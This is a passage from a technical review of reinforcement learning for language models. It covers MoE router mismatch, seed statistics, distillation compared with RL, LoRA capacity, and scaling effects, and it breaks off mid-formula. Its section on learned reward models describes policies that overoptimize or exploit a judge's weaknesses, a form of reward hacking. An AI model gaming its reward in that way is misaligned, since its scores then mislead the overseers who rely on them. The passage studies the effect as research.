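Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, which have a further source of instability. In each layer, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of the experts. The small numerical mismatch between the program that generates rollouts and the one that computes updates can change which experts the router picks when two are nearly tied. The training program may then assign a token a very different probability from the one it had during generation.

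*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this mismatch on about 20 million tokens of mathematics answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. About 10% of routing decisions differed between the programs, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The overall mismatch in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for an ordinary dense model with 8 billion parameters. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in Qwen3-30B-A3B as in the dense model.

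The solution, Rollout Routing Replay, records the experts used during generation and makes the training program use the same ones. This halved the divergence to 0.00075. The table shows when training collapsed without replay and the best average scores with and without it.

| Model and task | Collapse without replay | Best score without replay | Best score with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned, mathematics, 8 updates per batch | step 120 | 48.8 | 68.1 |
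| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned, mathematics, 1 update per batch | step 60 | 62.2 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base, mathematics, 1 update per batch | step 105 | 61.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, bug fixing | step 90 | 31.8 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mathematics | step 100 | 23.6 | 26.4 |

None of the runs with replay collapsed. With eight updates per batch, GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole answer, also avoided collapse without replay. In one run that did collapse, the two programs eventually disagreed by more than a factor of two on 10% of tokens.

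Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain why such a mismatch does damage. The reward applies to a whole answer, so the correct weight for the answer is the product of its token ratios, each comparing the current policy's probability in the training program with the original probability in the generating program. Writing each ratio as 1 + δ, where δ is the relative difference for that token, they show that the usual token-by-token method relies on the approximation

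(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)⋯(1 + δₙ) ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + ⋯ + δₙ

This approximation works only when the differences are small. For 1,000 tokens with δ = 0.0001 each, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.100. With δ = 0.001, the product is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2.00. Real differences vary in sign and partly cancel, but error can still accumulate over a long answer. The differences come from the mismatch between the programs and from changes to the policy since it generated the answer. Changes of expert can enlarge both.

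The experiments used a model of the same design, with 8-bit numbers for generation and 16-bit numbers for training to make the mismatch severe. With one update per batch, correcting each token's weight for the mismatch was enough to keep training stable. Without the correction, training collapsed rapidly, even with replay. With several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and some form of replay.

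This partly contradicts the results of Ma and colleagues. They found that replay alone prevented collapse with one update per batch, while a similar correction only delayed it in one of two cases. Zheng, Lin and colleagues suggest that the other experiments were too short, at 180 steps or fewer, and that their own low-precision setup was a harder test.

A third result suggests that the mismatch does not always cause problems. In *Relax* (2026), a paper on a training system, replay reduced the mismatch in Qwen3-30B-A3B by about 38%, but runs with and without replay followed the same reward curve. Whether the mismatch causes problems seems to depend on numerical precision, the length of training and the rest of the software.

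Replay has limits too. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes another training system, notes that replay may help little when generation and training run at the same time, because other sources of mismatch remain. *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that replay also changes the gradient, since the current policy might have chosen other experts. It proposes discarding the answers whose routing has changed most.

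These failures are a reason to expect trouble with many very large models, but they are caused by the mixture-of-experts architecture, not the number of parameters. Dense models of any size have no routing that could go wrong. Qwen3-30B-A3B had a larger mismatch than the dense 8-billion-parameter model, even though it uses fewer parameters per token. None of these studies compared mixture-of-experts models of several sizes using the same software, which would be necessary to learn whether size adds to the problem.

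### How many seeds a comparison needs

Ordinary spread and collapse need different numbers of runs. The easiest task is to compare two average scores when no runs fail. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives the usual formula for the number of seeds in each group:

n ≥ 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ/Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If σ is 1 point, three seeds per group are enough to detect a difference of 3 points.

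In that study, three supervised fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2%, 76.4% and 68.7%, so σ was 4.4 points. With that σ, detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take 11 seeds per group, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take 40. These seed counts are rough estimates, because the formula assumes approximately normal variation and most of that σ comes from one poor run.

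Testing whether larger models vary less from run to run means comparing the spread of their results, which is harder to estimate than an average. An 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference in standard deviation between two model sizes requires about 19 seeds at each size, and a 1.5-fold difference requires about 50. Each run also needs enough test answers to keep evaluation noise well below the spread between runs. Otherwise, the comparison mostly measures p(1 − p), the variance in scoring a single answer as right or wrong when the model's accuracy is p.

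Collapse is even harder to measure when it is rare. If 10% of runs collapse, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. Distinguishing a collapse rate of 10% from one of 30% takes about 60 runs at each size. The two failures in four Countdown runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%, and three runs without a collapse are compatible with any rate up to 63%. Most of the comparisons between sizes described here used three seeds per setting, so a size at which every run succeeded could still have a high risk of collapse.

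## Whether a small model's weights can hold a better policy

Repeated runs show how reliably reinforcement learning reaches a certain score, but not whether the network could represent a better policy than any of the runs found. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, tests this more directly. If the same network scores much higher after distillation, its capacity did not cause the lower score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that small models in general are limited by exploration rather than by what they can represent.

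### Distillation against reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* compares the two methods on the Qwen2.5 base model with 32 billion parameters. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The other had only supervised fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples generated with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 model.

Mistral made a similar comparison in *Magistral* (2025), using its own 24-billion-parameter model. The teacher was Magistral Medium, a larger model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. The table gives pass@1 in percent on the four benchmarks that both companies used.

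| Benchmark | 32B, RL alone | 32B, distilled | 24B, RL alone | 24B, distilled | 24B, distilled, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 70.7 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 95.4 | 93.2 | 95.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 63.4 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 55.8 |
| Average | 58.45 | 71.55 | 69.10 | 68.55 | 72.65 |

At 32 billion parameters, distillation scored 13 points higher than reinforcement learning, so the network could represent a far better policy than the one reinforcement learning had found. At 24 billion, the two methods scored about the same. Over all nine results that Mistral reports, distillation averages 60.71 and reinforcement learning 58.91, but two of the nine are majority votes over 64 answers. Without those two, distillation averages 54.2 and reinforcement learning 53.8.

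Mistral says its result contradicts DeepSeek's view that smaller models do better with distillation. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement, and no experiment separates their effects. Mistral started from an instruct model and DeepSeek from a base model. Mistral's teacher was also weaker, scoring 73.6% on AIME 2024 against 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Mistral also chose its training problems with unusual care, cutting 699,000 mathematics problems to 38,000, partly by discarding those that a 24-billion-parameter model solved too easily or never solved. The difficulty of the remaining problems therefore suited a model of that size.

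Reinforcement learning after distillation added another four points to Mistral's average, so the distilled score was not the network's limit either. ProRL and JustRL also used reinforcement learning to improve DeepSeek's distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters.

DeepSeek also distilled the same examples into smaller Qwen models. Their averages over the four benchmarks were 40.9% at 1.5 billion parameters, 58.8% at 7 billion and 69.0% at 14 billion. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model matched the 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning alone, and the 14-billion-parameter one beat it by ten points. A model evidently doesn't need 32 billion parameters to score 58%, although the 7-billion-parameter model had an advantage because it started from a version of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics.

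DeepSeek's early experiments with reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models repeated themselves and gained no accuracy. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity, and recommended large models for such work. Yet its distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 by reasoning at length, so a network of that size can use long reasoning, even if the early models could not learn to do so from their own attempts.

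### How little teaching is needed

The 800,000 examples might have taught the student new mathematics as well as a better way of working. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller set in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*. They collected the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, generated one DeepSeek-R1 solution to each, and kept every solution, although about 15% were wrong. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on this set for five passes.

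The distilled model scored 61.2% on AIME 2024. Three published models that others had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, scored 50.6%, 41.9% and 27.3%. On AIME 2025, the distilled model scored 50.0% and the best of the three scored 33.3%.

The model probably already had most of the mathematical knowledge it needed, since 920 solutions, some of them wrong, are unlikely to have taught it much. Distillation visibly changed how it reasoned. The distilled model often wrote words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which mark a doubt or a new approach, whereas the models trained with reinforcement learning kept the base model's fixed step-by-step style. When Hu and colleagues blocked these words, the distilled model's scores fell but stayed comparable, so it had learned more than just to use these words.

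This fits the starting-policy view well. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy samples, and the base model almost never changed course in the middle of a solution. A few hundred examples made that behavior common. They also made answers longer, with an average of 13,975 tokens on AIME 2024, compared with 7,916 for the best of the three other models. Part of the improvement may come from more computation per answer, but the same weights can still hold a policy that makes good use of longer answers.

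### Feedback on every token

In ordinary distillation the student learns from answers that the teacher wrote. On-policy distillation is closer to reinforcement learning because the student writes its own answers and the teacher only grades them, token by token. One common form of the grade is

reward for a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.1, the reward is log 5, or about 1.61. If the probabilities are reversed, the reward is about −1.61. A wrong solution can therefore be penalized mainly at the mistake, whereas GRPO penalizes every token equally.

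The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained on a teacher model's answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

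This comparison is better controlled than DeepSeek's because the model size, starting policy and source of the answers are all the same. On-policy distillation produced a better policy with a tenth of the compute, although that figure presumably excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

Distillation also raised pass@64, from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. The Qwen3 report interprets this as a sign that the student can reason in new ways. The result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning rarely expands the set of problems a model can solve. But each test has only 30 problems, so each increase represents one more problem solved.

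Results at smaller sizes support the same conclusion. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. A variant of on-policy distillation raised the 1.7B model's AIME 2024 score from 10% to above 41% within 150 updates. GRPO reached about 25% after 150 updates and only 35% after 240.

Developers have also raised the scores of finished models without making them larger. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the original Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 65.6% and 67.3% on AIME 2025, and a later 4-billion-parameter version scored 81.3%. Whatever produced the improvement, the original 4-billion-parameter model scored below what its size allows. The later version also improved on two multilingual tests, MMLU-ProX and INCLUDE, but stayed three to four points behind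 the older 8-billion-parameter model, so extra parameters may matter more for stored knowledge than for competition mathematics.

### What the teacher's size contributes

The student's weights can hold the better policy, but in most of these experiments the teacher that first discovered it was a larger model. Size could therefore still matter by limiting which policies a model can find through exploration, rather than which ones it can represent. DeepSeek similarly suggests that advances beyond existing models may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

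Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model found such a policy alone and finished level with the copy that had a teacher, which weakens the reply. The evidence is less encouraging at 1.7 billion parameters. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested a method in which the model serves as its own teacher. Across four sets of competition problems, Qwen3 1.7B averaged 34.0% before training and between 32.7% and 38.1% afterward, depending on the settings. Better feedback on each token evidently isn't enough if the teacher knows little more than the student.

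Students also tend to score below their teachers. DeepSeek-R1 averages 78.6% on the four benchmarks in the first table, seven points above its 32-billion-parameter student and 38 points above its 1.5-billion-parameter student. All of DeepSeek's students learned from the same examples, and the larger ones still mostly score higher, so distillation raises scores across the range of sizes without removing the advantage of size.

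A small student can outperform its teacher on a narrow task. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, a 0.6-billion-parameter student overtook its 8-billion-parameter teacher on Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying. The teacher had only 105 steps of GRPO training and scored 64.5%, so it may have had room to improve. With plain on-policy distillation, the student collapsed midway through training, then recovered but stayed below the teacher.

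### Very small students

Long reasoning traces can be poor training data for the smallest models. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on answers from one teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B. The teacher answered every prompt twice, once directly and once with its reasoning written out, and each student learned from one kind of answer. One set of prompts contained 300,000 mathematics problems and the other 1.3 million general ones. The table gives average accuracy in percent on open-ended mathematics questions, where the teacher scored 92.1%.

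| Student | Mathematics set, direct answers | Mathematics set, reasoning | General set, direct answers | General set, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.5 | 9.2 | 17.7 | 22.4 |
| 1.5B | 36.5 | 39.7 | 24.1 | 43.7 |
| 3B | 45.5 | 57.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 |
| 7B | 59.6 | 73.6 | 45.0 | 66.3 |
| 14B | 66.3 | 81.3 | 53.6 | 74.7 |

With the mathematics set, reasoning traces lowered the smallest model's accuracy and helped every larger one. The harm at 0.5 billion parameters extended to general open-ended questions, where the student trained on reasoning scored 8.2% and the one trained on direct answers scored 31.8%. Boizard and colleagues found that small students often pursued dead ends or restated the problem. At 0.5 billion parameters, wrong answers were about twice as long as right ones.

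This may be a limit of capacity, but the smallest student gained nearly five points from the reasoning traces in the larger, more varied general set, so it can learn something from them. Each model also trained for only one pass through the data.

Successful distillation proves that the student's weights can hold the policy, but failure doesn't prove that they lack the capacity, because the student may have had the wrong teacher, too few examples or traces that were too long. There is good evidence that reinforcement learning often stops short of what models from about 1.5 to 32 billion parameters can represent. That evidence gives little indication of where the true limits are, and at 0.5 billion parameters even the lower bound on performance is low.

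### How much information a reward carries

Capacity could also matter in a narrower way, if a small model lacked room to store what reinforcement learning teaches it. Experiments with LoRA test this by restricting how many parameters can change. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

where W stays fixed and α is a scaling constant. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r is the rank. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, which leaves 8,192 trainable numbers. Such an update responds to only one direction in the layer's input and shifts the output along only one direction.

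Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) argues that so small an update should be enough. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information. If the success rate is p, the exact average is

bits per rollout = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

One of the lab's experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, or 320,000 rollouts.

| Success rate p | Bits per rollout | Bits from 320,000 rollouts |
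|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 320,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 150,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 26,000 |

Even the largest total is only 40 kilobytes. A rank-1 adapter for the model in that experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about two bits per parameter, so the adapter can hold about 6 million bits, 19 times the maximum that training could supply. By the same rule, a whole model with 0.5 billion parameters can hold about a billion bits. The rewards from the 5.3 million rollouts in DeepSeek's 10,400-step run would fill about half a percent of that.

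The count includes only the rewards because they are the update's only source of information about which answers are right. Each rollout contributes its advantage multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability. The gradient depends on the model and on an answer the model has already written, so information about correctness enters only through the advantage. In principle, anyone with the starting weights, the problems, the random seed and the list of 320,000 grades could rerun the training and recover the final weights exactly.

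The argument has gaps, some of which Thinking Machines Lab points out. It applies to policy-gradient methods with one reward per answer, and other algorithms might extract more information. The figure of two bits per parameter comes from very long training on artificial data and does not measure how fast a network learns. A change can also be short to describe and still not fit a rank-1 update. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether such a small adapter works.

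### Training with very few parameters

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school and competition mathematics, and Qwen3 8B on a larger and harder set. In reinforcement learning, rank-1 adapters matched the peak performance of full fine-tuning to within the noise. In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset became too large for them, which shows that a shortage of trainable parameters is visible when there is one.

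A fair comparison needs a separate learning rate for each setup. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) shows that the best rate can also depend on the rank. In one common configuration, it is inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, so the best rate for rank 256 is a sixteenth of that for rank 1. When the update is divided by r, as in the formula above, the best rate stays roughly constant. The lab also got worse results when it adapted only the attention layers, even with as many trainable parameters.

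*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a Stanford student project, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, with three seeds per setting. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 37.5% to 55.3%, and LoRA at rank 1 raised it to 55.0%. Accuracy rose steadily from 46.7% at rank 4 to 54.7% at rank 256, but no higher rank did better than rank 1. The low score at rank 4 may be chance, since its three seeds had a standard deviation of 7 points. The large improvement over the starting model shows that the adapters did train, so the similar scores at very different ranks are not due to the training failure seen in some of Haque and colleagues' small models.

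Gernitis also replaced the single reward with a teacher's grade on every token, which should supply far more information and so require a higher rank. Rank 1 again matched full fine-tuning, at about 42%. Gernitis concludes that the amount of information does not determine the rank needed, but the test was too short to establish this. Training used 1,600 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens, so at one bit per token it supplied at most about 2.5 million bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 1.1 million parameters and, at two bits per parameter, could hold about 2.2 million bits.

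Distillation usually does better than reinforcement learning, but in the same experiment it finished 12 to 13 points lower. The teacher normally wrote about 3,200 tokens per answer, twice the student's limit, and the student's answers grew until they reached that limit. A low score after distillation can also result from the training recipe.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that can train far fewer parameters than rank-1 LoRA. It builds each update from fixed matrices, some derived from the original weights and some random, and trains only a few numbers that set how strongly to apply them. Many layers can share the same numbers. Training 13 parameters with GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 and 120 parameters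 reached only 83% and 84%.

Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits, while the rewards in the training run supplied up to 90,000, so most of that information was evidently unnecessary for this improvement. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the knowledge and training only had to change its style, such as by making its answers longer.

Some of the 15-point gain may be even more superficial. In the paper's other experiments, which take their baseline from earlier research, the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K. If a different test setup alone can raise the score by 12 points, a small update could gain a lot just by adapting to the prompt and answer format. The results on harder problems are therefore more convincing.

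### Whether larger models need fewer trained parameters

Morris and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on difficult mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The table shows how much of the gain from full fine-tuning each small update achieved. The number of trained parameters differs slightly between models, so each row covers a range.

| Trained parameters | 3B instruct | 7B instruct | 7B mathematics model |
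|---|---|---|---|
| 13–16 | 29% | 66% | – |
| 196–252 | 80% | 87% | 29% |
| 392–504 | 88% | 95% | 70% |
| 100,352–129,024 | 93% | 96% | 80% |

The larger instruct model needed fewer trained parameters than the smaller one to achieve the same share of the gain. Morris and colleagues found the same trend on GSM8K across the Qwen2.5 instruct family, where larger models needed smaller updates to reach 95% of their best performance. They expect trillion-parameter models to need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks.

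Factors other than size also matter. The two 7-billion-parameter models differ more from each other than the 3- and 7-billion-parameter instruct models do. With 196 trained parameters, the instruct version achieved 87% of its possible gain and the mathematics version 29%. The mathematics version had more to gain and had not gone through the same instruction tuning. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for equal performance. With 100 trained parameters, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 60% on GSM8K and the Qwen model of the same size scored 74%. A larger model may need a smaller update mainly because its starting policy is already closer to the desired one. All these tasks are mathematical, and other skills might need larger changes.

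None of this suggests that small models run out of trainable parameters. The 3-billion-parameter instruct model averaged 46.1% with 504 trained parameters and 48.0% with all 3.1 billion, while the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.2% with only 196. Even with about 16 million times as many trained parameters, the smaller model finished five points lower, so a shortage of them cannot explain the difference. The original weights might explain it, because they contain the knowledge and skills that such a small update draws on. Those depend on both the size of the network and its pretraining.

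## Settings in which larger models gain less

Most experiments so far have used problems whose answers a program can check. Outside that setting, the advantage of larger models is less consistent. Larger models have sometimes gained less than smaller ones when another model supplied the reward, and have sometimes lost more performance on problems they were not training on.

### Learned reward models

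No program can check whether a story is good or a reply is helpful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead collect human comparisons of pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model predicts these preferences imperfectly, and it usually stays fixed while the policy changes.

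Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained GLM-4 policies of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters against the same 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 points for the largest. Gains also shrank with policy size under a 200-billion-parameter reward model. When they trained the 9-billion-parameter policy for longer, its reward kept rising after most of its reasoning scores had levelled off. They suspect that errors in the reward model are part of the problem.

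Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already found something similar in an artificial setup. They replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as an answer's true quality. They trained much smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters to score well on the smaller reward models. The larger policy started with a higher true score and gained less. The difference was clearest with best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers. This method doesn't train the policy, so poor learning by the larger policy can't be the whole explanation.

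Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the larger policy did not exploit the judge's mistakes sooner than the smaller one. True quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy for both sizes. The researchers acknowledge that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

In the most detailed later study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write short stories. Each policy wrote two stories per prompt, a 4-billion-parameter judge picked the better one, and DPO made the policy more likely to write stories like it. A separate 32-billion-parameter evaluator rated the results on an Elo scale.

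When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher ratings across the whole range of sizes. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy still reached the highest rating, but it peaked at about step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, which would be contrary to what Gao and colleagues saw, but each setting had only one run.

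These ratings measure a policy's final quality rather than its improvement during training, so they don't contradict the smaller gains that Hou and colleagues reported. The ratings also come from a learned model, which had matched readers' votes on 79% of human-written story pairs. It gave high ratings to one policy that opened 94% of its stories with the same line.

### Why a fixed judge limits a stronger policy

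A judge's random errors weaken the signal. Suppose its score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that when optimization raises the score, only part of the rise is real:

real share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the variance of answer quality and the variance of the judge's errors are both 1, half of the rise in the judge's score reflects better answers. A stronger policy may write answers that differ less in quality. If the variance of quality drops to 0.25 while the judge's errors stay the same, only a fifth of the rise reflects better answers. Gao and colleagues did not apply the formula to policies of different strength, but it would explain why a better policy gains less from the same judge.

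Random error alone would slow improvement without ever reversing it. The reversal comes when training moves the policy toward answers unlike those the judge learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the judge's training data, it may go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the true gain as

R = d · (α − β · log d)

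where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β · d. In their experiments α hardly depended on the judge's size, while β fell as the judge grew. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak out to d = 4.5 and raises it to 1.79. A better judge therefore allows more training before quality falls.

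Raychev and colleagues recorded such a reversal with a policy and a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters each. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose by 163 Elo points, while its rating from the separate evaluator fell by 301. A drop of that size means the evaluator would prefer the later policy's story to the earlier one's only about 15% of the time.

Larger judges usually help. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with verdict-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and measured ratings of 1467, 1513 and 1630, respectively, averaged over each run's five best checkpoints. In the Nemotron-Cascade project, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest reward model gave the best results on a chat benchmark and about 3 points more on AIME 2025 than the smallest.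 Training with the smallest mainly made the policy's answers longer.

More comparison data also helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best achievable true reward followed √(log M), which rises by only 40% over that range. Log M fitted almost as well.

Another option is to keep the judge up to date. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights the judge's existing training data to match the answers the current policy writes. This method reached a higher final reward without new data, while ordinary training stagnated early, so at least part of the limit comes from the judge rather than the policy's size.

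### Headroom and the choice of measure

A policy's headroom is the distance between its starting score and the maximum. A policy with little headroom cannot gain many points, however good its reward is. The table shows five hypothetical models that learn equally well, in that training adds 1 to each model's log-odds of a correct answer.

| Starting score | Final score | Gain in points | Final score ÷ starting score | Share of failures removed |
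|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3% | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3% |
| 20% | 40.5% | 20.5 | 2.0 | 26% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 1.5 | 46% |
| 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 | 1.1 | 58% |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 | 1.0 | 62% |

The model that starts at 50% gains the most percentage points, while the weakest and strongest models gain very few. The weakest model improves most if gains are measured by the ratio of final to starting score, and the strongest improves most if they are measured by the share of failures removed.

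Test difficulty can therefore determine which model size appears to learn better. If a small model starts at 2% and a large one at 50%, the large one gains seven times as many points. On an easier test, where they start at 50% and 95%, the small one gains about seven times as many.

Real results follow this pattern. Tan and colleagues' larger models gained more points on hard problems. On the much easier GSM8K, Ba and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model gained more points with GRPO than their 7-billion-parameter one. Bansal and colleagues found equal gains at 1 and 4 billion parameters, but they also measured gains in points, so the gains might not be equal by another measure.

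Larger models' smaller room for improvement probably explains only part of the decline in gains that Hou and colleagues found. Their 9-billion-parameter policy started at an average of 32.3% on the three benchmarks, so a gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its failures. For a gain of 1.9 points to remove the same share, the 200-billion-parameter policy would have had to start at about 71%. Hou and colleagues don't give starting scores for the larger policies, but 71% would have been very high for a model of that time. DeepSeek-R1, released the following year, averages about 78% on a similar set of benchmarks. The judge's errors could account for the rest of the decline, as could the training strategy, which was the same for every size.

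### Harm to other problems

Training on one problem also changes a model's answers to others, because the same weights produce all of them. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, approximate the effect of one small update as

change in log-probability of another answer ≈ η · A · K

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of the answer in the update, and K is the dot product of the two answers' gradients. K is positive when the same change in the weights makes both answers more likely. Penalizing a wrong answer therefore also suppresses a correct answer to another problem if K is positive, and reinforcing a right answer does so if K is negative. Nguyen and colleagues call this negative interference.

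Nguyen and colleagues sampled four answers per training problem from the base model and tracked how likely the correct ones remained during GRPO training. These answers became steadily less likely over 500 steps, while each update had a growing effect on answers outside its batch. They reported that this interference was more severe in Qwen2.5-Math-7B than in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

The table shows the changes in their benchmark scores, in percentage points. The last two columns use hundreds of attempts per problem or more.

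| Benchmark | pass@1, 1.5B | pass@1, 7B | pass@k, 1.5B | pass@k, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +5.4 | +11.0 | −8.1 | +2.9 |
| AIME 2025 | +4.1 | +7.2 | −3.8 | −9.0 |
| MATH-500 | +13.8 | +20.7 | −0.6 | −3.2 |
| Minerva | +7.1 | +17.8 | −5.6 | −6.3 |

The larger model lost more pass@k on three of the four benchmarks. But its average loss was 3.9 points, versus 4.5 for the smaller model, because its pass@k rose on AIME 2024. On each AIME, the changes amount to at most three problems. The larger model gained more pass@1 on every benchmark. The claim that RL fine-tuning harms larger models more is therefore plausible but weakly supported.

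Nguyen and colleagues attribute the losses to a winner-take-all effect, in which problems that the model already often solves supply most of the successful answers, and so most of the learning. The harm to the 7-billion-parameter model depended on the training recipe. When the researchers trained it only on problems where its single most likely answer was wrong, and penalized it for forgetting the base model's answers, its pass@k finished above the base model's on all four benchmarks, and its pass@1 stayed within about two points of ordinary GRPO's.

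Training on mathematics can also harm other kinds of reasoning. Tan and colleagues tested their trained models on 200 Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to match people with attributes such as nationality and job. Some of the larger models got worse at these puzzles as training continued. The researchers suggest that intensive training on mathematics interfered with the skills the puzzles need.

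The decline was clearest at 14 billion parameters rather than 72 billion, so the harm did not simply grow with size. The smallest models may also have scored too low for a decline to show. A model that solves 2% of the puzzles can drop by at most two percentage points, which would be hard to distinguish from noise with 200 puzzles.

### Agents trained from scratch in games

Agents that learn a game from scratch show how size affects reinforcement learning without pretraining. The choice of measure matters here too, because equal increases in a game score can require very different amounts of skill. In StarPilot, a space shooter, an agent needs some ability to aim and dodge to go from 5 points to 10, but little additional skill to go from 15 to 20.

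Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore replaced the score with what they call intrinsic performance, the least compute with which a network of any size in the same family reaches that score. They fitted it with

I^(−β) = (Nc/N)^a + (Ec/E)^b

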